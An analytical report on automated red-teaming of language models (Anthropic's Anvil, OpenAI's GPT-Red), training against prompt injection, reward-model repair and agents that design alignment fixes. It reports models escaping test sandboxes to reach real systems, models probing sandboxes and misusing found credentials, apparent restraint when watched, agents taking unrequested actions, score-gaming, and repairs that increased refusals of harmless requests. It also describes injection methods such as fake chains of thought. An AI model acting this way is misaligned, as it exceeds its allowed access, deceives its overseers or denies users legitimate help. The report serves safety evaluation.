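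In a further test, the attackers tried to make models reveal their hidden reasoning, which Anthropic does not want users to extract. The worst leaks obtained by people and by Anvil were about equally severe, but Anvil had better coverage. After as many requests as the human experts needed for their first substantial leak, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. All these figures are Anthropic's own, as reported by 智东西, and they show that Anvil is thorough and fast on problems that people had already defined.

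### How much the two sides overlap

Anthropic also compared the kinds of attack that Anvil and human testers had used against the biological safeguards, to see whether Anvil could replace the testers. Claude read samples of both groups' attempts, summarised the methods and grouped them into 54 classes. Thirty classes appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample and six only in Anvil's.

| | Anvil used it | Anvil did not |
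|---|---|---|
| People used it | 30 | 18 |
| People did not | 6 | unknown |

Anvil therefore rediscovered 30 of the 48 classes of methods that people had used, or 63%. People had used a larger share of Anvil's classes, 30 of 36, or 83%.

The number missing from the table, the count of classes that neither side found, is the one a developer would most like to have. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to solve a similar problem, counting the fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If few do, the lake must hold many more fish than they have caught. A developer can apply the method here by treating the human sample as one catch and Anvil's as the other.

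Suppose that there are *N* classes in all and that the two sides searched independently. Anvil found 30 of the 48 human classes, so its chance of finding any given class was about 30/48. It found 36 classes altogether, so 36/*N* should be about 30/48, which gives

*N* = 48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58.

As the two sides had seen 54 classes between them, only about four would remain undiscovered.

The estimate is probably too low because the two sides did not search independently. Anthropic's researchers could give Anvil starting strategies drawn from known attacks. Claude has also learned from public writing, which includes a good deal about jailbreaks, and the human testers could read the same material. Shared starting points increase the overlap between the two sides' findings, even if neither side searched thoroughly for other possible attacks.

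The estimated number of undiscovered classes is the number found only by people, times the number found only by Anvil, divided by the number found by both, which gives 18 × 6 / 30, or 3.6. Now suppose that 20 of the 30 shared classes were well-known methods that both sides were certain to try. Only the other ten are evidence of independent discovery, and the estimate rises to 18 × 6 / 10, or about 11. The true number of shared starting points is unknown, so 11 is only an illustration. Differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low. If some classes are easy for everyone to find and others hard for everyone, the overlap will consist mainly of the easy ones.

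The result also depends on how finely Claude divided the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues used models to label the attacks from their competition, grouped the more than 150,000 resulting descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced those to 27 strategies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, reclassifies the 27 strategies and separates offers of reward from threats, which Dziemian and colleagues treat as a single strategy. A finer division of Anthropic's data would probably have produced fewer matches between people and Anvil, and a higher estimate of what both had missed. The result is also uncertain because Claude read only a sample of Anvil's attempts, and Anvil may have used some of the 18 "human" classes in the rest.

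The classes that only people used were less effective, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Part of this difference may be due to how well each side carried out its ideas, since Anvil also had the higher average score in 21 of the 30 classes that both used. Some of the 18 classes that only people used might therefore work better if Anvil used them. This makes it sensible to give an automated attacker the methods that people find, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

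### Who found the fake chain of thought

OpenAI also claims that GPT-Red discovered a kind of attack its researchers had not seen before, which they call the fake chain of thought. A chain of thought is the working text a model writes for itself before it answers. In this attack, the planted text imitates a chain of thought, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's conclusions for its own. If GPT-Red invented the attack, automated attackers can do more than apply human ideas thoroughly.

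After MIT Technology Review published an article on GPT-Red, a team from outside OpenAI contacted the magazine to say it had found a very similar attack at around the same time. The team's work was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found the attack before the team first described it in a blog post. Wallace and colleagues have since added a footnote to their paper, in which they credit Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell with concurrent work and maintain that the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it. Neither the article nor the paper gives the date of GPT-Red's discovery, so outsiders can't check who was first.

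The competition also casts doubt on the claim, because many people were using this kind of attack there in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues counted 13,878 uses of fake chains of thought, of which 4.3% succeeded, the highest rate of any of their 27 strategies. They could not tell whether the attack would work as well on models that reason before answering, because Gray Swan had turned reasoning off in most of the models. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.1, with reasoning set to high, resisted only 5.2% of a set of direct injections of this kind, which OpenAI had collected from an attacker that specialised in them.

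GPT-Red may well have found the attack without help, even if people found it first. That people also found it is encouraging in one respect, because it means GPT-Red finds weaknesses that real adversaries would find. But it also makes the attack a poor example of something only an automated attacker could have discovered.

### Weaknesses that automated attackers miss

GPT-Red misses some attacks because of gaps in its training. MIT Technology Review reports that it is not very good at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would find easy, or at attacks that use images. Wallace and colleagues say that it has had less training on both and that they plan to add more. The comparison with human attackers on GPT-5.1 could not have revealed the weakness in conversational attacks, because each attack in Gray Swan's competition had to work in a single turn.

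Long conversations matter because people often get harmful help gradually. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes a post in which Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well and still go wrong by the fifth. Automated attackers don't have to be weak at long conversations, since Anvil's sessions can run over many turns. GPT-Red can probably improve too if OpenAI gives it more practice.

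A harder problem is that an automated attacker searches only where people have told it to look. In the vending-machine test, people chose prices and orders as the targets, and GPT-Red worked out how to attack them. A thief would have chosen both the targets and the methods, and might have noticed a way to profit that OpenAI's researchers never considered. In Anthropic's cybersecurity test, experts went outside the scenario they had been given by bringing in a second model. More computing power lets an automated attacker search the scenarios it is given more thoroughly, but someone still has to notice when an important one is missing.

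Automated attackers also need a judge, and some harms are hard for any judge to recognise. One reason, which Anthropic gives in discussing its Fable 5 model, is that the same help can be legitimate or harmful depending on who receives it. For example, authorised security testers and criminals both break into systems and move through their networks. A judge that sees only the conversation may be unable to tell who is doing the work and with whose permission. Counting every such answer as a failure will lead the attacker to report many false weaknesses, while counting none will lead it to miss real ones.

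A judge can also measure the wrong thing. In the post that Ryan quotes, Anthropic gives the example of a user who is thinking about suicide. A model that refuses to discuss suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a user who needed support or a way to reach human help. An attacker rewarded for getting past refusals gets no reward for finding this failure, because the refusal counts as a successful defence.

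Finally, a model can do serious harm when nobody is attacking it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That incident prompted Anthropic to review old transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the review uncovered three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

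In these tests, the models had ordinary assignments with no planted instructions, and they exceeded the limits that people meant to set. An attacker like GPT-Red, which looks for text that will take control of a defender, is not designed to find such failures. Resistance to its attacks would not prevent them either, since a model can ignore every planted instruction and still exceed those limits while pursuing its own task.

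Anthropic has built a separate test for this, called Siren. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that researchers set up 26 sandboxes, closed environments where agents work, and left a configuration error or an easily found flaw in each. They gave Claude models routine maintenance jobs, some of which the models couldn't finish from inside. Login credentials and other things that could help were outside the sandbox. Some messages urged the model to hurry or to look everywhere, but none gave it permission to leave.

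Six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The four most recent looked outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5. The newer models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic's researchers do not know whether the newer models held back because of their training or because they suspected someone was watching.

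Automated attackers can find holes in a sandbox before a model comes across them during ordinary work, but they cannot establish whether the model would use a hole they missed. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic has begun using unreleased models to search its virtualization systems, the software that keeps test environments apart, for ways to escape. Its review of recent internal tests found several configuration errors that models had exploited, though none had led to a breach of an outside system.

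## Training models on the attacks that were found

A developer can fix a hole in a test environment by changing the environment. But if a model obeys instructions planted in a web page, the developer has to restrict what the model can do or train it to behave differently. OpenAI does both. It trained GPT-5.6 to resist such instructions by putting GPT-Red's prompt injections into the model's practice tasks and rewarding it for ignoring them and finishing the work.

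### From attack to training example

GPT-5.6 was trained on the same kinds of scenario as GPT-Red's defenders, ordinary training tasks in which GPT-Red had altered one part of the material. Wallace and colleagues give an example in their paper of the behaviour they wanted. A user asks a coding agent to finish a small web project. When the agent runs the project's checks, the output includes a false notice that a settings file lacks a required step. This step would download and run a stranger's program. GPT-5.5 added the step and ran it, whereas GPT-5.6 ran the ordinary checks and built the project without it.

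The model earns a reward only if it both ignores the injection and completes the task. If it ignores the injection with probability *q* and then completes the task with probability *c*, its average reward is *q* × *c*. A model that gives up whenever it sees suspicious text has a *c* of zero and earns nothing. Skipping the web page or file that contains the injection often fails too, because the task depends on other information there.

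The attacks also have to be of the right difficulty. In many common forms of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose the reward is one when the attack fails and zero when it succeeds. If the attack succeeds in a share *p* of the attempts, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is highest when the attack works half the time. It is zero when the attack always or never works, because every attempt earns the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. As the model improves, the success rate of old attacks falls towards zero and the model stops learning from them, so the developer needs a steady supply of new ones.

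GPT-5.6 did not take part in GPT-Red's self-play. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red had finished its own training before it generated the injections for GPT-5.6. For one set of GPT-Red's attacks, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack worked on a defender over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. This made the test harder than a random split would have, but GPT-5.6 may be less robust than if it had also trained on the stronger attacks.

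### Why volume and variety matter

Training reinforces any rule that earns the reward, including a shallow one. If the training set contains only a few hundred attacks, the model sees each one many times and can earn the full reward by recognising their typical wording, without learning that instructions in a tool's output have no authority. Such a model will fail when an attacker rewords the attack. If the set instead contains a very large number of attacks in many styles and settings, no list of telltale phrases covers them all, and the model does better by checking where an instruction came from.

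OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, contains some evidence of this problem. OpenAI tested successive models on two sets of known indirect injections. The first set targets connectors, which link a model to services such as email and calendars. The second targets web search and function calls, which are requests a model sends to outside programs. The attacks in the second set are stronger but have largely the same format. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted. Sol is the largest of the three versions of GPT-5.6.

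| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack on connectors, but 30% of the attacks in a stronger set succeeded. The model may have memorised patterns in the first set, or the second set may simply have been harder. The scores fit either explanation, but they do show that a model can resist almost all familiar attacks and still have a serious weakness.

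### Three attackers compared

Wallace and colleagues' comparison of three attackers is the best evidence on which attacks to train with. The small defender trained against the self-play attacker improved faster and became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, with or without queries.

Training needs attacks of the right difficulty, which would explain this result. A fixed attacker's usual methods soon stop working, and the defender has little left to learn from them. Queries help the attacker keep finding weaknesses for longer, and an attacker that learns can develop new methods.

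The tests may have favoured the self-play defender, however. Five of the six sets of attacks in OpenAI's direct-injection tests came from its own automated attackers. OpenAI had trained the attackers behind at least four of those sets, so the self-play defender had probably practised on attacks of a similar style. The sixth set, Tensor Trust, came from an online game in which people attacked each other's defences. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the tests written by models are closer to what the defenders saw in training. For this experiment, they report the average over the tests, which does not show how much of the advantage remained on the human attacks.

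The experiment also differs from OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6. None of the small defenders trained on a recorded set of attacks, so the experiment does not test whether a large enough set avoids memorisation. GPT-5.6 learned from an attacker that, like the two fixed ones, was no longer learning, but it was much stronger than they were. If the result holds at full scale, OpenAI might make the production model more robust by letting GPT-Red keep learning while that model trains.

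### What the production scores count

OpenAI has published several scores for GPT-5.6, with failure rates from 0.05% to nearly 23%. The table lists every score as a failure rate.

| Attacks | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest direct-injection test | Best model four months earlier, rate not given | One-sixth as many failures | Ratio between two models |
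| Fake chains of thought | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) | 4.1% | Share of recorded attacks that worked |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Not given | 0.05% | Successes per attempt |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | Not given | Under 4% | Successes per attempt |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Over 90% (GPT-5) | Under 23% | Share of selected attacks that worked |

The sixfold improvement is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the name of the earlier model. A drop from 60% to 10% and a drop from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold, but they would mean very different things to someone deciding whether to trust the model with a mailbox.

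The figures for fake chains of thought are clearer. Resistance to these attacks rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. But this is only one class of attack, and GPT-Red often uses it, so GPT-5.6 probably trained on many examples of it. Some of the remaining 4.1% may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues say that mislabeled or ambiguous cases can keep any model from a perfect score.

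The 0.05% looks so small partly because OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defender. In a hypothetical test where GPT-Red makes 100 queries in each of 20 scenarios and succeeds once, the rate per query is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%, but the rate per scenario is 1 in 20, or 5%. The 0.05% is therefore not comparable to the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. OpenAI also removed ambiguous tasks from this test and made the grader harder to exploit, so a defender gets fewer undeserved failures than under the older rules.

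Indirect injections worked about 75 times as often per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the smallest version. The differences are modest, but the most capable model was not the most robust. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that even at these rates, a sizable number of attacks get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

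The gap between direct and indirect injections has two likely causes. First, in a direct injection, the forbidden instruction comes from the user and contradicts a rule from the system or the developer, so the model can follow whichever source ranks higher. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in a web page or email that the model needs for its task, so the model has to separate useful facts from instructions in the same text. Second, the direct test uses task types similar to those in OpenAI's training, while the indirect test uses scenarios like those of Gray Swan's competition, which OpenAI kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues add that the indirect test overstates what a real attacker could achieve, because it leaves out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products.

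The figures of over 90% and under 23%, which OpenAI gave to MIT Technology Review, come from attacks that OpenAI picked for their strength. Such attacks will succeed more often than the average across all of GPT-Red's attempts, which include many failed drafts. The comparison between the two models may also be biased. If OpenAI chose attacks that had beaten older models, that choice partly explains GPT-5's high failure rate. GPT-5.6 would then do better even if it were no more robust in general, because attacks tailored to one model often fail on another. Still, the drop is so large that selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

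OpenAI measured these scores on the version of GPT-5.6 that it released in July, and Wallace and colleagues ran their tests at roughly the high reasoning setting. In August OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a different version but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work, where agents are more exposed to planted text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the August release, covers tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because most conversations use it. Its robustness section reports a perfect score on the connector injections, which GPT-5.5 Instant had already achieved, but no result against GPT-Red.

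### How much of the gain comes from GPT-Red

OpenAI's comparisons between releases do not isolate the effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks, because OpenAI changed much else in its models' training over the several releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6.

It is also unclear whether the first model OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners was GPT-5.2, as the technical paper states, or GPT-5.3, as the company's announcement states. Failures on the connector test fell from 35.1% for GPT-5.1 to 2.9% for GPT-5.2, the biggest improvement between versions. Training on these attacks may have caused that drop if it began with GPT-5.2, but not if it began with GPT-5.3.

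Jailbreak results provide a rough comparison group. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as resistant to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injections better only because it was more capable, it should probably have resisted jailbreaks better too. This suggests that training aimed at prompt injection made the difference. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks from that of any other prompt injection training OpenAI did, and OpenAI calls the jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive".

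Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6's robustness rose during its training run. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of releases because it follows one model over time, but the model was learning many other things in the same run. Training GPT-5.6 again without GPT-Red's attacks would isolate their effect but would be expensive. The same comparison on a smaller model would be enough for a first answer, and OpenAI already has the setup from its three-attacker experiment.

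### Over-refusal and lost capability

A model can resist injections by becoming too suspicious. For example, a user might ask an assistant to follow the setup instructions in a file or to do what a colleague's email requests. An assistant that had learned to ignore all instructions in files and emails would score very well against attacks but fail at both tasks.

OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for general ability and designed special tasks to detect over-refusal. It reports that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected" and concludes that the model became better at resisting malicious instructions, not more inclined to refuse. But neither the announcement nor the technical paper gives over-refusal scores or describes the tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether they included cases like the colleague's email. The claim is plausible, since GPT-5.6 had to finish its tasks to earn the reward.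 It still needs evidence, because Paulus and colleagues saw one of their small models become much more likely to refuse harmless requests after similar training.

Published capability scores don't show whether training on attacks made a model less capable, because a new model usually gains from many improvements at once, which can hide a loss from one part of its training. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical assistance, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5, but it could still have lost some capability from training on attacks.

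Users may also notice refusals caused by OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks, which are unrelated to GPT-Red. These safeguards include classifiers that monitor the model as it works, and they block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity in GPT-5.6 Sol than in earlier models. OpenAI admits that the safeguards hinder some legitimate users, and lets those users retry a request on a less capable model.

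OpenAI found that GPT-5.6, despite its resistance to planted instructions, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, for instance by taking actions nobody had asked for. This behavior was still rare, and nothing links it to the training on attacks. A test of prompt injection would not reveal it.

### Repairing the reward model as well

All of this training depends on the reward being right. Many developers train models with a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score answers. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, more training will make that answer more common. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for mistakes in both the reward model and the model being trained, and repairs the reward model first.

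ARES uses an attacker with 8 billion parameters, called the Safety Mentor. It builds each harmful request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and also writes one harmful and one safe answer. The model under test then answers the request, and a judge scores its answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Separately, the reward model scores the two prepared answers, which shows whether it prefers the harmful one. The most serious cases occur when the model gives a harmful answer and the reward model favors it, because training would then not correct the mistake.

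When an attack succeeds, ARES becomes more likely to use the same ingredients again. It multiplies the weight *w* of each ingredient as follows:

*w*′ = min( *w* × [1 + 0.2 × *s*_judge / 5 + 0.2 × min(*s*_rm / 40, 1)], 0.15 )

Here *s*_judge is the judge's harm score and *s*_rm is the reward model's score. A single success can raise a weight by at most 40%, and the cap of 0.15 is meant to stop one ingredient from dominating. ARES also raises the weight of the whole category so that it tries related ideas.

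Liang and colleagues repair the models in two stages. They first retrain the reward model on the cases it misjudged, then use the corrected reward model to train the main model on the requests that had drawn harmful answers. Both stages include examples of ordinary helpfulness and of harmless requests that look suspicious. The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using 4,000 of ARES's own examples, and compared it with the same two-stage repair using a general safety collection of 10,800 examples.

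| Measure | Before repair | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 80% | 77% | 82% |

The general safety data gave the better result on MMLU, but ARES did better on safety with fewer than half as many examples, so a small set aimed at a model's actual weaknesses can improve safety more than a large general one. Sampling the ingredients uniformly instead of adaptively lowered the share of safe answers on HarmBench from 95% to 88%.

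Repairing the reward model seems to account for much of the gain. With 3,000 of ARES's attacks and the original reward model, the main model gave safe answers to 86% of HarmBench requests. With both repairs, it reached 91% after only 2,000 examples. The two experiments were not designed for direct comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both also covered only single text requests. OpenAI's improved grading for direct injections addresses a similar problem, but ARES has not shown that its method works for agents that use tools.

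Liang and colleagues then attacked the repaired model with the same system. The share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They describe many of the remaining cases as ambiguous, and argue that removing them all would make the model refuse too much. In one experiment, they left out the harmless requests that look suspicious. Safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 97% to 99%, but wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 10% to 19%.

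## AI agents that design the repair themselves

OpenAI's researchers decided how GPT-5.6 would learn from GPT-Red's attacks, and Liang and colleagues designed the two-stage repair that ARES applies. An AI agent can also design the repair. It receives a model with a known failure, proposes a training method to fix it, runs the training, checks the score and tries again. People still choose which failure to repair and how to score the result.

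### Choosing the data and the settings

An early agent of this kind, the Automated Alignment Agent or A3, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in March 2026. It starts from one example of unwanted behaviour and guesses what kind of request provokes it (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, *A3*, 2026). For each guess, the agent generates 20 harmful requests and 20 similar but harmless ones, then uses the model's answers to make the next guess. After ten rounds it has 50 to 60 guesses. It keeps some of the most unusual ones for a final test and trains the model on most of the others.

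The training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The agent controls settings such as the learning rate and the mix of harmful, harmless and ordinary requests, and revises them over 30 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues tested A3 mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. One target was sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. On A3's own final test, the repaired model was sycophantic in 5.3% of cases, just missing the goal of under 5%. On an established outside benchmark, the rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, but the second result suggests that the agent's questions covered only part of the problem. The model's general ability hardly changed.

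A3 helped a Llama model of similar size much less, lowering its failure rate by little more than two percentage points. The agent had devoted 85% of the training to ordinary material so that the model would not lose existing knowledge. This caution was justified, because the settings used for Qwen cut the Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 46% to 12%.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* introduced agents that work on the more open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that these agents outperformed human researchers.

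### Choosing the method as well

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), went further than A3 by letting agents choose the training method. The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the study used an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

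Four agents first survey the published research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one chooses a method and writes a short paper about it before training, so it cannot adjust the explanation to fit the result. A monitoring model reads the code and blocks any method that uses test questions or copies answers from a stronger model. Training takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the new model, and the agent posts the result where the other agents can see it and build on the code.

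The score for each benchmark *b* is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

closed(*b*) = (score_*b* − baseline_*b*) / (1 − baseline_*b*)

If a model resists 60% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of three to five such figures, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Figures of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

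The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. Most of them refined techniques from the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on published work.

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with restrictions to test how much the freedom to choose a method helped. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap, even when they could make up any data they liked. The figure rose to 18.7% when the agents could also train the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% with no restriction. A3 had reduced sycophancy with supervised fine-tuning alone, but the August score is stricter because poor progress on one benchmark lowers the whole score. Each condition was run only once, on one small model.

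### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The research team tested each idea in three training runs and scored the results with the same tests. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea.

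| Failure | Human ideas | Highest-scoring human idea | Agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |

The human column lists safety scores without applying the study's check on general ability. The power-seeking idea, for example, failed that check, which would officially reduce its score to zero.

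The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted a written plan and never saw how it did, while the agents typically saw 150 or more scores and could change their approach after each one. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the winning method works. An agent that tested one method 150 times would get a best score above that method's true average. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants may not have been the strongest available, since researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time and better incentives.

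Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates the result with a wider gap on deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for people. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. Comparing the best on each side gives 82% for the agents and 68% for people.

On deception, the human researcher and the agent also had much the same idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The human researcher focused the training on questions where the model gave in. The agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything. The agents' lead here probably comes more from refining the idea than from starting with a better one.

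Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they did not, and found no clear difference in scores. All the agents had read the same published research, though, so both groups were drawing on human ideas.

### Unseen tests and larger models

For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For instance, the visible tests for prompt injection included attacks from the Tensor Trust game, while the hidden one involved an agent using tools. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method improved on the untrained model's score on the hidden benchmark.

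They also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which a model invents new scenarios and converses with the model under test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The repaired models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length.

The team tested whether the methods work at a larger scale by reapplying each one to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about the biggest commercial systems. The researchers had also used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for this test, so Petri is the more independent check.

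### The 15,000-fold claim

In these experiments the agent was far more capable than the model it repaired. Developers may eventually need a model to help align a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 to repair, a copy saved before most of its alignment training. The checkpoint was only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to its 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

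Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to address ten failures at once. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and scored them with Petri audits. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect result, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says that the winning solution, with just over 2,000 training examples, was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure", but does not say how it measured efficiency. If the ratio refers to training examples, and the solution used the 2,400 that the researchers report, the production procedure used about 36 million. The ratio might instead refer to the amount of text or computing power. The study does not contain the 15,000 figure. It compares the 2,400 examples with two published procedures from other developers, one that used roughly 300,000 pairs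 of answers (125 times as many) and another that used over 1.4 million (about 580 times as many).

Even if the ratio is correct for training examples, it leaves out the work of searching for a solution. If each of the 50 solutions had 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 produced 120,000 in all, and the ratio drops from 15,000 to 300. The audits that scored each solution would add to the cost.

The two procedures also had different tasks. The 2,400 examples built on some supervised alignment training that the checkpoint had already received. The production procedure reached a higher score and has to deal with a wider range of failures, including political bias, which the study did not measure. The researchers also did not test whether the repair would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Sonnet 5 chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and Chen and colleagues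 report no separate hidden test for this run. The evidence supports the smaller claim that about 2,400 well-chosen examples can produce most of the improvement on one audit of ten failures.

### Restoring a model's refusals

In a much smaller experiment in November, Skye and Eam (2026, *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*) gave a general coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a version of Gemma 4 modified to remove its refusals. The agent had 12 hours and a server with one graphics processor to make the 12-billion-parameter open model safe again without making it useless.

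GPT-6.1 Sol could test its attempts without limit on 338 development questions. Skye and Eam reserved another 337 questions to test the version it chose. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, graded every answer three times. The score combined five measures, including avoiding harmful help and giving permissible help. The chosen version was trained on 1,098 conversations, some of them repeated. The table shows results on the 337 reserved questions.

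| Measure | Official Gemma 4 | Refusals removed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Judgments of harmful help | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Judgments of refusing a harmless request | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

The repaired model gave less harmful help than the official release, but refused about three times as many harmless requests. Skye and Eam had limited any increase in such refusals to five points. The winning repair stayed within that limit on the development questions but exceeded it on the held-out ones.

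The held-out questions were also a mild test, because both sets came from the same two public collections, XSTest and StrongREJECT. Testing a model on new questions from a familiar source can detect memorised answers, but it doesn't measure how the model handles other kinds of request. Skye and Eam left out biological and medical questions, and they report no test of general ability. GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote training examples, which the August study forbade. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Gemma imitating a stronger model's answers, and a developer repairing its newest model has no stronger model for it to imitate.

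### A better score without better behaviour

An agent that optimises a score may raise it without improving the model's behaviour, or while making that behaviour worse. Chen and colleagues showed this by giving a team of agents only one prompt injection benchmark to work on. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model did worse than before training. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark. All three improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on tests they had not seen was close to zero.

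Using several benchmarks makes this harder, but the agents still have an incentive to make models refuse more. In week-long runs on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 out of 100 but failed the researchers' check for over-refusal. The best version to pass every check reached only 21.6. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 failed the one for over-refusal.

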